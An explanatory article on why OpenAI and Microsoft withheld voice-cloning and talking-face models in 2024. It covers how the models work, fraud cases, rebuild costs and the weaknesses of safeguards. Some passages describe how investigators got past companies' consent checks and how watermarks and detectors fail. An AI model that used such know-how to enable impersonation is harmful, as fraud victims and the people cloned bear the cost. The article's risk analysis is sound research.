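# Withholding voice-cloning and talking-face models over impersonation risk

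## What OpenAI and Microsoft held back in 2024, and why

OpenAI built Voice Engine, and Microsoft researchers built VASA-1 and VALL-E 2. These generative AI models imitate a particular person's voice or face from very little material. The companies announced all three between March and June 2024 but kept them from the general public, citing the risk that people would use them to impersonate others.

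Voice Engine takes text and a 15-second recording of someone speaking, and produces audio of the text in a voice close to that person's. VALL-E 2 does the same with shorter samples, which last three, five or ten seconds in Microsoft's demonstrations. VASA-1 takes one image of a face and a recording of speech, and produces a video of that face speaking the recorded words, with matching lips, shifting eyes and a moving head. The recording can come from anyone, but VASA-1 does not generate speech itself, so someone who wanted to fake both a person's face and voice would also need a genuine recording of that person or a second tool to imitate the voice.

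Voice cloning is the generation of new speech that sounds like a particular person, using a recording of that person. VASA-1 is a talking-face model, which turns a single picture of a face and a speech recording into a video of that face speaking. All three models are zero-shot, meaning they can work from one short sample of a voice or face that was not in their training data, with no further training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *VALL-E 2* that early systems for copying an unfamiliar speaker often needed an extra round of training or complex hand-designed features. Zero-shot models matter for impersonation because far more people have fifteen seconds of clean speech online than have hours of it.

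### How the models work

OpenAI has published only a brief account of how Voice Engine works, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). The company trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts, so that it learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given text aloud. The model produces speech by diffusion, which means it starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the audio matches how the speaker in the sample would say the words.

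VALL-E 2 treats speech more like text. A neural codec, a program that compresses sound, turns the voice sample into a sequence of codes, eight for each time step. The model receives these codes, the sample's transcript and the new text, then continues the sequence of codes much as a chatbot continues a sentence. One part of the model predicts the first code at each step, and another fills in the remaining seven. A decoder then converts the codes back into sound.

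*VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder that separates the fixed parts of the picture, appearance and identity, from head pose and expression. A diffusion model generates head and face movements to fit the audio, and a decoder applies them to the fixed parts to draw the frames. The system is fast enough for live conversation. On a desktop computer with one high-end graphics card, it generates video at up to 40 frames a second after a delay of 170 milliseconds, according to Microsoft's *VASA-1* project page.

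A developer can let others use a model like these in several ways. It can publish open weights, the model files, which anyone can download and run and which the developer cannot effectively recall. It can keep the files and offer an API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the developer's machines. Or it can build the model into a product that exposes only some of its functions. Neither company published weights for these models, but OpenAI had been offering Voice Engine's speech to the public for six months before it announced the model by name.

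### Voice Engine from 2022 to June 2024

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and tested the prototype internally on public and private voice samples. In the summer of 2023, it began demonstrating the technology to policymakers. That September, it used the model for ChatGPT's voice mode, which offered five voices made with professional actors. In November, it opened a text-to-speech API with six preset voices, which OpenAI chose and users could not replace with their own. An actor had recorded a 15-second sample for each voice.

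The preset voices in the API were already cloned from real people who had agreed to the work. OpenAI held back the option to supply a different sample.

OpenAI did let a few organisations use its voice-cloning technology. *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (September 2023) mentioned that Spotify was piloting it to translate podcasts into other languages in the podcasters' own voices. Late in 2023 OpenAI began private tests of Voice Engine with a small group of trusted partners, who used it under contract. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) describes several of their projects. HeyGen, a company that makes video avatars, translated speakers into other languages while keeping their voices and accents. Dimagi, which builds tools for community health workers, combined Voice Engine with GPT-4 to give the workers spoken feedback in languages including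 Swahili and Sheng. Three doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a sample from a video she had recorded for a school project.

OpenAI had planned to add its voice-cloning feature to its API on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, the news site TechCrunch reported a year later. The date came from a draft blog post that TechCrunch had seen, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*. According to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which relays TechCrunch's report, the first users would have been 100 developers whose applications offered a "social benefit" or showed "innovative and responsible" uses. OpenAI had set prices of $15 per million units of text for standard voices and $30 for high-quality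 ones.

The draft proves only that someone at OpenAI had prepared for that date. The number of developers is better supported, because OpenAI gave it to reporters at the time. The Japan Times (2024) reported on 30 March that the company had planned to admit up to 100 developers through an application process and had so far shared the tool with about 10. A spokesperson attributed the change to feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers.

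OpenAI's post of 29 March, which introduced Voice Engine to the public, does not mention this episode, so someone who read only the post would assume that the small preview was the original plan rather than a reduced version of it. The original plan was also limited, to 100 vetted developers, and the feedback seems to have changed the size of the first release more than the general approach. OpenAI was still commercially interested in voice. It had filed a trademark application on 19 March that pointed towards speech recognition and voice assistants, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024).

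In its follow-up post of 7 June, OpenAI described Voice Engine as "not widely available yet". It also extended the restriction to GPT-4o, a newer model that produces audio directly, which would speak only in preset voices on general release.

### What each company committed to

None of the three announcements ruled out a later release. OpenAI wrote that it was choosing to "preview but not widely release this technology at this time", and that public discussion and the small tests would inform a later decision about whether and how to deploy it at scale. It gave no date and set no criteria for Voice Engine to meet, but it said any broad deployment of synthetic voices should include a check that the original speaker had consented and a block on voices too similar to those of prominent people.

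In Microsoft's VALL-E 2 paper, first posted on 8 June 2024, Chen and colleagues called the model "purely a research project" and wrote that they currently had "no plans to incorporate VALL-E 2 into a product" or to widen public access. The same words appear on Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page. They describe Microsoft's intentions, so the company could change its plans without breaking a commitment. The researchers added that if the model were "generalized to unseen speakers in the real world", it should include a procedure for getting the speaker's approval and a model that detects synthetic speech. They presumably meant any use outside the laboratory, since a zero-shot model already copies unseen speakers.

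Microsoft set a condition for releasing VASA-1. In a research post that The Stack, a technology news site, dates to 15 April 2024, the team said it would not release a demo, an API, a product or further implementation details "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly" and in line with "proper regulations". Taken literally, this is close to a permanent refusal, because nobody can be certain how strangers will use a general-purpose tool. The phrase "proper regulations" is also vague, since it could mean existing law or laws that no legislature had yet written. In Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it*, Kevin Surace, who chairs the authentication company Token, doubted that regulation could work at all, given how much of the field is open source. He still expected businesses to be using such tools within months or years,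 and read Microsoft's position as a pause while it worked out "the privacy and usage issues".

The condition has only ever appeared on the project page. The first version of the paper, posted on 16 April, has a section on social impact that covers impersonation but not release. A later revision moved that discussion into Appendix A and added a detector for VASA-1's videos, but still included nothing about release. The condition is still on the project page, so its absence from the appendix does not mean that Microsoft withdrew it. The team used softer wording for a successor, VASA-3D, a 2025 model that builds a three-dimensional talking head from one portrait. On its project page, Xu, Chen and colleagues wrote that they were not making the models public "at this time", and they did not mention regulation.

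The companies also differed in how much they disclosed about their methods. Microsoft's researchers described their architecture and training objectives in detail and named the public datasets they used. They withheld the trained models and, for VASA-1, a private collection of videos of about 3,500 people. OpenAI let millions of people hear Voice Engine's output but disclosed far less that would help a capable laboratory reproduce the model.

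### The reasons they gave

Impersonation is the one risk common to all three announcements. Microsoft conceded that VASA-1 "could still potentially be misused for impersonating humans". For VALL-E 2, it listed impersonating a specific speaker and "spoofing voice identification", or fooling a system that recognises people by their voices. OpenAI wrote of "serious risks, which are especially top of mind in an election year"; the United States held a presidential election that November.

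Press accounts put this more strongly. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Release Of Voice Cloning Tool, Amid Election Concerns* reported that OpenAI "concludes it is too risky currently to release" the tool. The Stack compared VASA-1 with Voicebox, a speech model that Meta had withheld in 2023, and linked to an earlier article whose headline included the words "too dangerous to release". Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft used that phrase in these announcements. Jeff Harris, a member of OpenAI's product staff, came closest in an interview that appears in Techinewzz's *OpenAI built a voice cloning tool, but you can’t use it… yet* (2024). He said the company wanted to "understand the landscape of where this tech is dangerous" and to have protections in place.

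OpenAI said it did not yet know enough to decide whether to release its voice-cloning model. That is a weaker claim than "too dangerous to release", which implies that someone had measured the danger and found it over a limit. Microsoft played down the realism of VASA-1, noting that its videos still contained identifiable flaws and fell short of real footage.

Many people would think of fraud as the first misuse of this technology, but OpenAI's March 2024 post does not use the word. The post's advice to banks makes little sense, though, unless fraud is a concern. OpenAI had named fraud in September 2023, when it warned of "the potential for malicious actors to impersonate public figures or commit fraud" and gave this as its reason for limiting the technology to voice chat. Microsoft did not mention fraud in its statements on either model. In the coverage of VASA-1, Thomas Claburn of The Register,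 quoted by Biometric Update, raised the subject and tied the model to a US Federal Trade Commission proposal on AI impersonation fraud.

### The benefits claimed, and what OpenAI asked of others

Both companies argued that the technology was worth having. Microsoft's researchers expected VASA-1 to widen access to education, help people who have difficulty communicating, and offer companionship or therapeutic support. They suggested using VALL-E 2 for translation, journalism and entertainment, and to generate speech for people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually paralyses the muscles. These uses were still hypothetical, but OpenAI had working pilots. The hospital case is the most persuasive of them because no preset voice could have done the same for that patient. It also shows why the benefit is hard to separate from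 the risk, because the doctors needed only a few seconds of an old home video to help her, and an impersonator can also find a clip that short.

OpenAI used the preview to urge institutions to phase out voice-based authentication, which some banks use to let callers into their accounts. It also called for policies to protect people's voices from unwanted use in AI, public education about deceptive AI content, and faster work on techniques that trace where audio and video come from. In June it listed the same four items as goals of the preview.

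These requests apply regardless of what OpenAI did with Voice Engine. The company wrote that people needed to understand where the technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". A bank that identifies customers by voice is vulnerable once criminals can get a good cloning tool from any developer.

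## How to judge the danger each model added

If criminals can already clone a voice well enough with another developer's tool, withholding Voice Engine prevents only the harm it would have added. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this added harm "marginal risk". They define it for open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow.

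The method has six steps. An analyst describes the threat and the people behind it, works out how much of that harm happens already, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the new model makes things worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The method also suits models that nobody planned to publish as open weights, because it allows other comparisons. For Voice Engine, the natural comparison is between a world where OpenAI sells voice cloning through an API and one with only the cloning tools others already offer.

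Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the danger of automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They found that open models added considerably to the danger of fake sexual images of real people, because the models let unskilled users target a particular person and few defences work. Voice cloning also lets unskilled users target a particular person, but some defences are easy to adopt. Banks can drop voice authentication, as OpenAI urged, and families can agree on a code word.

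In early 2024, OpenAI had little research of this kind to guide its decision. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed one published analysis for each of seven kinds of misuse, including voice-cloning scams, and found six of the seven incomplete. Their method leaves out the benefits of a release, so even a good estimate of marginal risk would not be enough to decide whether to release a model.

### How VALL-E 2 copies a voice

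VALL-E 2 is the easiest of the three models to assess because Microsoft published both the method and the test results. Its codec, the open-source EnCodec, turns about every 13 milliseconds of audio into eight codes, so a three-second voice sample becomes roughly 1,800 codes for the model to continue.

The model draws the first code at each step from the probabilities $p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x)$, where $x$ is the text and $c_{<t}$ is the first codes of all earlier steps, starting with those from the sample. The training has no separate step for imitation. In the audiobooks that Microsoft used, a recording that begins in one voice nearly always continues in it, so the most likely continuation of a sample is more speech from the same person.

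When Chen and colleagues removed the sample from the input of the network that predicts these first codes, the output largely stopped resembling the speaker. Its similarity to the speaker's voice, which a speaker-recognition program scored on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.639 to 0.169.

VALL-E 2 improved on the original VALL-E, from 2023, mainly in reliability. VALL-E drew codes at random according to their probabilities, which sometimes produced wrong or missing words. Restricting it to the most likely codes could trap it in a loop, such as endless silence. VALL-E 2 first draws from the most likely codes, then draws again from the full range if its choice appeared more than once in the previous ten. Speech-recognition software got 3.1% of the words wrong in VALL-E's output and 1.5% in VALL-E 2's, compared with 1.6% in real recordings.

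### The claim of human parity

Chen and colleagues describe VALL-E 2 as the first zero-shot system to reach "human parity", which they define as scoring at least as well as real recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. For the listening test, they hired 20 native speakers of American English. The raters judged one clone for each of 100 speakers, 40 from LibriSpeech (audiobook readings) and 60 from VCTK (sentences read in a wide range of English accents).

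| Measure | VALL-E 2 | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners' rating of similarity, 1 to 5 (LibriSpeech) | 4.61 | 4.13 |
| Listeners' rating of naturalness against the real recording, −3 to 3 (LibriSpeech) | +0.033 | 0 |
| Software's similarity score, −1 to 1 (LibriSpeech) | 0.643 | 0.779 |
| Listeners' rating of similarity with a ten-second sample, 1 to 5 (VCTK) | 3.95 | 4.74 |

On LibriSpeech, listeners rated VALL-E 2's clones as more like the speaker than the speaker's own recordings, while the software rated them as clearly less so. This is probably partly because the listeners compared each clip with the sample VALL-E 2 had copied. A person's pace, mood and distance from the microphone vary between recordings. VALL-E 2 copies these along with the voice, so a clone can resemble the sample more closely than another genuine recording of the person does. The rating of 4.61 therefore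 measures closeness to one clip, which is easier to achieve than passing for the person in general.

The software picks up traces that listeners miss or ignore. Compressing a real recording with the codec and decoding it, without any cloning, lowers its score from 0.779 to 0.715. This drop accounts for nearly half the gap between the clones and the real recordings. The naturalness result of +0.033 is too small to show that the clones sound better than real speech, but it suggests that listeners had no clear preference.

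The VCTK results are weaker. With a three-second sample, the clones' similarity rating roughly matched that of real recordings, at 4.42 against 4.47. With ten seconds, the rating rose for real recordings and fell for the clones, although the software scored the clones as more similar than before. A variant that processes the codes in pairs did better, at 4.26, but fell short of the real recordings.

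Chen and colleagues limit their claim to these two datasets. Both consist of recordings of people reading aloud in English, and the LibriSpeech readings come from the same audiobook project as the training data. Neither can show how convincing a clone would sound when arguing, crying or speaking over a bad phone line, or whether it would fool someone who knew the speaker. An impersonator can also make several versions and keep the best, which the main test leaves out. Picking the best of five raised the software's similarity score from 0.643 to 0.687.

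### Whether people can hear the difference

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a much larger experiment than Microsoft's, collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. For each judgment, a listener heard two clips and answered whether the same person was speaking in both. Tang and Groh made each clone with Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial system, from a different recording than the one it would be compared with. This avoids one weakness of Microsoft's test, because a clone gains less from copying the mood or microphone of its source clip.

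Listeners answered "same" for 69% of pairs of real recordings by one speaker, 59% of pairs of a real recording and a clone of that speaker, and 26% of pairs of real recordings by two different people of similar background, age and gender. The rate for clones was therefore about three quarters of the way from the rate for two different people to the rate for one speaker. Results varied widely between clones, and for about a quarter of them most listeners heard a different speaker.

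Tang and Groh also tested how well eleven speech models predict these judgments. The best model accounted for 61% of the explainable variation, so a similarity score like the one in Microsoft's paper is only a rough guide to whether people will believe a clone. Listeners did not identify the speaker in about 78% of the judgments. Parents know their children's voices far better than these listeners knew the speakers' voices, which may help them notice a bad clone, but they would also be listening in a panic.

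Recognising a voice and spotting a fake are separate tasks. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners mistook a commercial clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They were right about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated, compared with 50% for guessing. The 80% figure is well above Tang and Groh's 59%, probably because the two teams used different cloning systems, speakers and instructions.

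Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tried to get closer to a real scam by writing four scam-call openings, such as a bank warning and a lottery win. Human readers and AI voices delivered each one in calm and urgent versions. The 22 participants classified the 16 clips with a mean accuracy of 37.5%, which is worse than guessing. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI clips also contained. The study used only two human readers and two AI voices, so one odd-sounding reader could have shifted the average substantially. The AI voices were also stock voices that didn't imitate anyone, so the result concerns generated speech in general rather than cloning.

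These experiments show what anyone could achieve with commercial tools by 2025 and 2026, which is the baseline for judging how much danger releasing Voice Engine or VALL-E 2 would add today. None of the experiments tested either model.

### How VASA-1 animates a face

VASA-1 generates movement separately from identity, and its training method lets it do this from a single photograph. Microsoft's researchers took two frames, A and B, from a video of one person. They redrew A with B's expression, and B with A's head pose. The two pictures should then match, so the training penalised any difference between them as a sign that the system had confused pose with expression. It also penalised changes to a face's identity when the system applied another person's movements to it, which raised a measure of identity preservation from 0.72 to 0.80.

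Because the movements contain no information about identity, the model can learn them from thousands of strangers and apply them to any face. Animating a particular person therefore requires no video of that person. The user can also set the gaze direction, distance from the camera and emotion.

VASA-1's speed adds a separate danger because the model can keep up with a live conversation on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. An impersonator who can already imitate someone's voice live could, in principle, answer questions on a video call with that person's face.

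Microsoft's researchers measured the realism of VASA-1 with a video distance score, which compares statistical features of generated clips with those of real ones. Lower is better. VASA-1 scored 105.88, about half the 209.77 of the best of three earlier systems but more than three times the 29.25 of real video. On one measure of lip synchronisation it scored better than real video, 7.957 to 7.192, because the researchers had set it to follow the audio especially closely. None of these scores measures whether a viewer would mistake a generated clip for a real one.

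The researchers also trained a detector that told VASA-1's videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. It may do much worse on other models' videos because, unlike a watermark, which the developer adds on purpose, the traces it has to learn are whatever a generator happens to leave, such as skin texture that moves wrongly. Other generators may leave different traces, and compressing or re-filming a video can remove them. Microsoft treats general detection as a separate project, and reports that adding VASA-1's videos to the training data clearly helped detectors to generalise.

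Even against VASA-1 alone, a detector that is 97.8% accurate would flag more real videos than fake ones if fakes were rare. Suppose that one video in a thousand on a platform came from VASA-1, and that the detector erred equally often on real and fake videos. Out of 100,000 videos, it would catch about 98 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 2,200 real ones.

### What it would cost to rebuild the models

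Withholding a model adds little protection if a criminal group can cheaply build its own from the published paper. Training the part of VASA-1 that encodes and draws faces took about seven days on a workstation with four Nvidia RTX A6000 cards, and training the part that generates movement took about three more. If both stages used the same machine, the total is about 960 GPU-hours (10 days × 24 hours × 4 cards).

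Kapoor and colleagues give a February 2024 cloud price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia A100, a more powerful card than the A6000. At that rate the bill comes to about $1,730, and it would stay under $9,000 even if rental prices rose fivefold. Using the same method, Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Llama 2, Meta's family of language models, cost around $6 million.

This price covers one successful run by people who already know what to do. It leaves out the failed runs, the salaries, the data and the expertise of a team at one of the world's largest computing companies. VASA-1 was trained on about 500,000 short clips, some from a public collection and the rest from Microsoft's private one. The private data may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since a version of the movement generator trained on a tenth of the clips still beat the earlier systems, with a video distance of 147.4.

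Rebuilding VALL-E 2 would take more hardware but no private data. Chen and colleagues trained it on 16 Nvidia V100 cards, an older type, with 50,000 hours of public audiobooks from about 7,000 readers. They do not give the training time, so the same calculation can't be done here. They found that 10,000 hours of audio worked nearly as well on LibriSpeech, and they took the codec and the decoder ready-made from open-source projects. For both models, the need for skilled people looks like a bigger barrier than money. That would stop most individual fraudsters, but not a well-funded group or a company that wanted to sell a similar tool.

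### Fraud cases and losses

A well-known case from January 2024 shows what impersonators could do before any of the three announcements. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted ordering the call, and the US Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the audio for him, said it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

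In the same month, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The employee transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to the fraudsters. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from public footage.

The impersonators did not need the withheld models in either case. The marginal risk of Voice Engine looks small for a scripted robocall, because an existing tool produced the audio for a dollar. VASA-1 might have added more to the Arup fraud, because a generated face could respond to questions live, unlike a prepared video. It could also remove a common warning sign, lip movements that do not quite match speech. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center,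 describes this mismatch in fake job applicants.

Scammers also use cloned voices in frauds against families. Arshad (2026) reports one such case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, along with a marketing professor's view that a familiar voice lowers people's defences.

Loss figures indicate the scale of AI-related fraud, but they do not isolate voice cloning. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, out of $20.9 billion for all complaints. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. In those scams, criminals use AI mainly to run many written conversations at once, though some also use fake videos and voices of celebrities. The closest figure to voice cloning is just over $5 million for "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble.

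That $5 million could be too high or too low. A caller can pose as a grandchild without AI, so some of the losses may not involve cloning. But many victims never report a fraud, and the FBI notes that many do not realise how far AI was involved. The bureau also counts some cloned-voice scams in other categories, such as fake payment requests from company executives, where AI-related losses exceeded $30 million.

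The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has a much larger figure of $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. That total covers texts, emails and social media as well as phone calls, and some of the costliest scams begin with just a fake security alert from a bank. Impersonation was evidently profitable without a convincing voice. A cloned voice might still make a call more likely to succeed, but these totals don't measure by how much. The FBI's figures also can't show whether AI-related losses rose or fell after the companies' decisions in 2024, because its report has no comparable AI category for 2023 or 2024.

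## How to choose who gets access, and on what conditions

A developer that expects its model to add some harm can still let a few people use it, or let everyone use part of it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can run to systems that anyone can download in full. Five arrangements matter most for voice cloning.

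| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only (VALL-E 2, VASA-1) | Outsiders cannot run the model, though skilled teams can try to rebuild it | They get no use from it, and outside researchers cannot test it |
| Trusted partners (Voice Engine's cloning) | Strangers cannot make clones, and the developer can drop a partner that breaks the terms | People without a contract get nothing |
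| Preset voices (OpenAI's text-to-speech API) | Users cannot copy a person of their choice | Users cannot speak in their own voice or recover one they have lost |
| Restricted paid service (ElevenLabs since February 2023) | Users cannot stay anonymous so easily, and the provider can ban them | They pay, identify themselves and accept monitoring |
| Open weights (GPT-2 since November 2019) | Almost nothing, because users can remove any built-in controls | They need their own hardware and some skill |

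Preset voices fit awkwardly into this order. They reach far more people than a partner programme but don't include the cloning function that worries the developer, which is why OpenAI could offer preset voices and a partner programme at the same time. Preset voices can still be used for fraud that needs only a convincing stranger, such as a fake call from a bank.

The main practical question is whether the model stays on the developer's machines. If it does, Solaiman notes, the developer can track users, limit their requests and withdraw access. These controls can fail, since users share passwords and files leak. In 2022 Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a while before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. But keeping a model closed means that only the developer's staff can study it properly, the public sees only the examples the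 company picks, and a few rich companies gain more influence over the field.

### GPT-2, the first staged release

OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 is the best-documented case of staged release, where a developer expands access in steps and reviews the results after each one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. In February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It withheld the others because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI later called staged release its "original" plan, but MIT Technology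 Review reported that the company switched to it only in May, after first withholding the full code.

Four universities and institutes studied the unreleased versions of GPT-2 under contract. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the small increase between the last two scores as a reason for publishing the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system would need to catch 99.9% or more.

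OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2 after monitoring public forums, where it found some talk of misuse but no working tools. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method would miss governments and organised criminals. The finding may mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

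Meanwhile, other people's decisions had weakened the restriction. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. A group at Brown University published its copy, partly to show that it could be done, while a student in Munich decided against publishing his after talking to researchers. By November, larger models from other developers were already public, so the last stage of OpenAI's release served more as a demonstration than as protection. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give others a test case of a complete staged release.

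Jeremy Howard, who teaches machine learning, had foreseen much of this within days of the first announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that rebuilding the full model would cost around $100,000, including trial and error. He argued that withholding it would therefore provide at least a couple of months of "breathing room". It would also shut out small organisations, including some that might build defences, but not a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign. Howard did not know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

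Releasing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, suits voice models less well. GPT-2's smaller versions were sensible to release first because they wrote less convincing text. With Voice Engine, OpenAI found it notable that even "a small model" could create realistic voices, so a smaller version might not be much safer. It makes more sense to stage access as OpenAI did, by limiting who could use the model and whose voices it could copy.

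### Two withheld voice models and one open beta

Microsoft published the first VALL-E paper, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, in January 2023 without releasing the code. The paper names impersonation as a risk and says someone could build a detector, but does not provide one.

Within months, withholding VALL-E had made work harder for other researchers. Meta's researchers wanted to compare it with their own speech model in *Voicebox* (2023), but they could not get a copy. They had to leave VALL-E out of their listening tests, ask Microsoft's team for one of its scores, and write their own version to compare speeds. The restriction did not hold Meta back for long, though, and Voicebox had a word error rate of 1.9%, compared with 5.9% for VALL-E.

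In *Introducing Voicebox* (16 June 2023), Meta said it was not releasing the Voicebox model or code "at this time" because of "potential risks of misuse". The Stack reported that Meta was waiting until people could detect synthetic speech more easily, but Meta set no such condition in its post. It did promote a "highly effective" classifier for telling Voicebox's output from real speech.

That classifier scored 100% at telling Voicebox's output from untouched recordings. The researchers then tested it against real recordings that had also gone through a vocoder, the program that turns a model's output into sound. Accuracy fell to 90.7% for clips that Voicebox had almost entirely generated and 70.4% for clips in which it had replaced about 30% of the speech. The researchers concluded that the perfect score probably came from recognising traces of the vocoder. A detector like this may wrongly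 flag real speech that has been through similar software.

By contrast, the start-up ElevenLabs opened a public beta on 23 January 2023, according to Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*, and let anonymous users clone voices for free. A week later it reported "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". Vice found clips on the forum 4chan in which a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf* and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks. A post containing many of the clips linked to the ElevenLabs beta, which suggests but does not prove that users made them with it.

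ElevenLabs began restricting access almost immediately. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reported that the company asked for payment details and, on 1 February, announced that it would remove free users' access to custom voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content, and launch a detector. ElevenLabs also said it could trace any clip to the account that made it.

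Lajka's (2023) story for the Associated Press, *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, gives two reasons to doubt that this was enough. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, pointed out that tracing a clip does not undo its effects: "The damage is done." The AP also used a free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence within minutes, so people who disliked ElevenLabs' new rules could use another tool.

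ElevenLabs' voice-cloning beta is still better evidence for caution than anything from GPT-2's release. OpenAI spent nine months looking for misuse of its text generator and found little, whereas users abused the ElevenLabs beta within a week and seem to have needed no particular skill.

### Six safeguards and how they fail

OpenAI imposed five safeguards on Voice Engine's partners and called for a sixth, a list of protected voices, before any broad release.

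OpenAI's partners agreed by contract not to impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right. This works fairly well on an established company, because OpenAI knows who it is and can cut off its access, but it does little to deter someone who signs up with a false name and a stolen card. OpenAI reduced that risk by forbidding partners to build tools that let individual users create their own voices. That rule also excludes people who want to copy their own voice for honest reasons.

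**Consent.** OpenAI's terms required explicit, informed consent from the original speaker. A service can also check for consent itself, which is called consent verification. In 2025 Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, examined these checks at six voice-cloning companies. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four lacked basic protections. At ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, the investigators cloned an employee's voice from existing audio after little more than ticking a box to say they had the right to, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

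The other two companies, Resemble AI and Descript, asked for more. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the investigators got round this check easily, NBC Miami reported. Descript required the user to record a specific consent statement. This is harder to fake unless the user already has a clone of the voice from another service, so how well even a careful company's check works depends partly on its competitors' checks.

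Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique spoken statement, along with watermarks, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). A spoken statement would not suit people who have lost fluent speech, like the hospital patient in Rhode Island. They would need another way to consent, such as having a doctor vouch for them.

Partners had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. This rule prevents honest users from misleading people by accident, for example when a teaching app talks to a child. But an impersonator won't disclose it, and a spoken or written notice can be lost when someone reposts a short clip.

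**Watermarks.** OpenAI put a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, in Voice Engine's audio so that it could trace where a clip came from. Tracing works only if the signal survives later changes to the audio. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) reports that existing methods for adding a watermark to finished speech fail under the routine processing involved in storing and sending audio. The paper's own method held up better in tests, so the weakness may be partly fixable. OpenAI did not describe its watermark in either of its 2024 posts, so we can't tell from them how far this result applies to Voice Engine.

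Even a durable watermark identifies only the output of companies that use one, so its absence does not show that a recording is real. It would also help an investigator with a saved clip more than a parent on the phone, who has no detector running.

**Monitoring.** A provider that runs the model on its own machines can look for suspicious patterns, such as one account cloning dozens of voices, and stop them. Single requests are much harder to judge, because a script in which a son begs for bail money could come from a fraudster or a radio dramatist. Monitoring also lets the provider see what honest customers write, including patients who use the tool to speak. The provider can no longer monitor use once people can download the weights and run the model themselves.

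A provider can block the cloning of certain protected voices, using what OpenAI called a "no-go voice list". According to ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?*, the company's list blocks clones that approximate the voices of prominent public figures, and it is still working to extend the list to other languages and considering more names. Such a list could stop another fake Biden robocall, but it would not stop a scammer from deceiving a family with a clone of their daughter's voice if she is not famous.

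The list also needs a similarity threshold. Different people can sound alike, as Tang and Groh's listeners found, so a strict threshold will turn away some customers who happen to sound like a politician, and a loose one will let some imitations through.

### Whether "proper regulations" can be checked

Microsoft made the release of VASA-1 depend partly on "proper regulations". This requirement might be easier to check now than in April 2024, because the European Union has since brought in rules on synthetic media.

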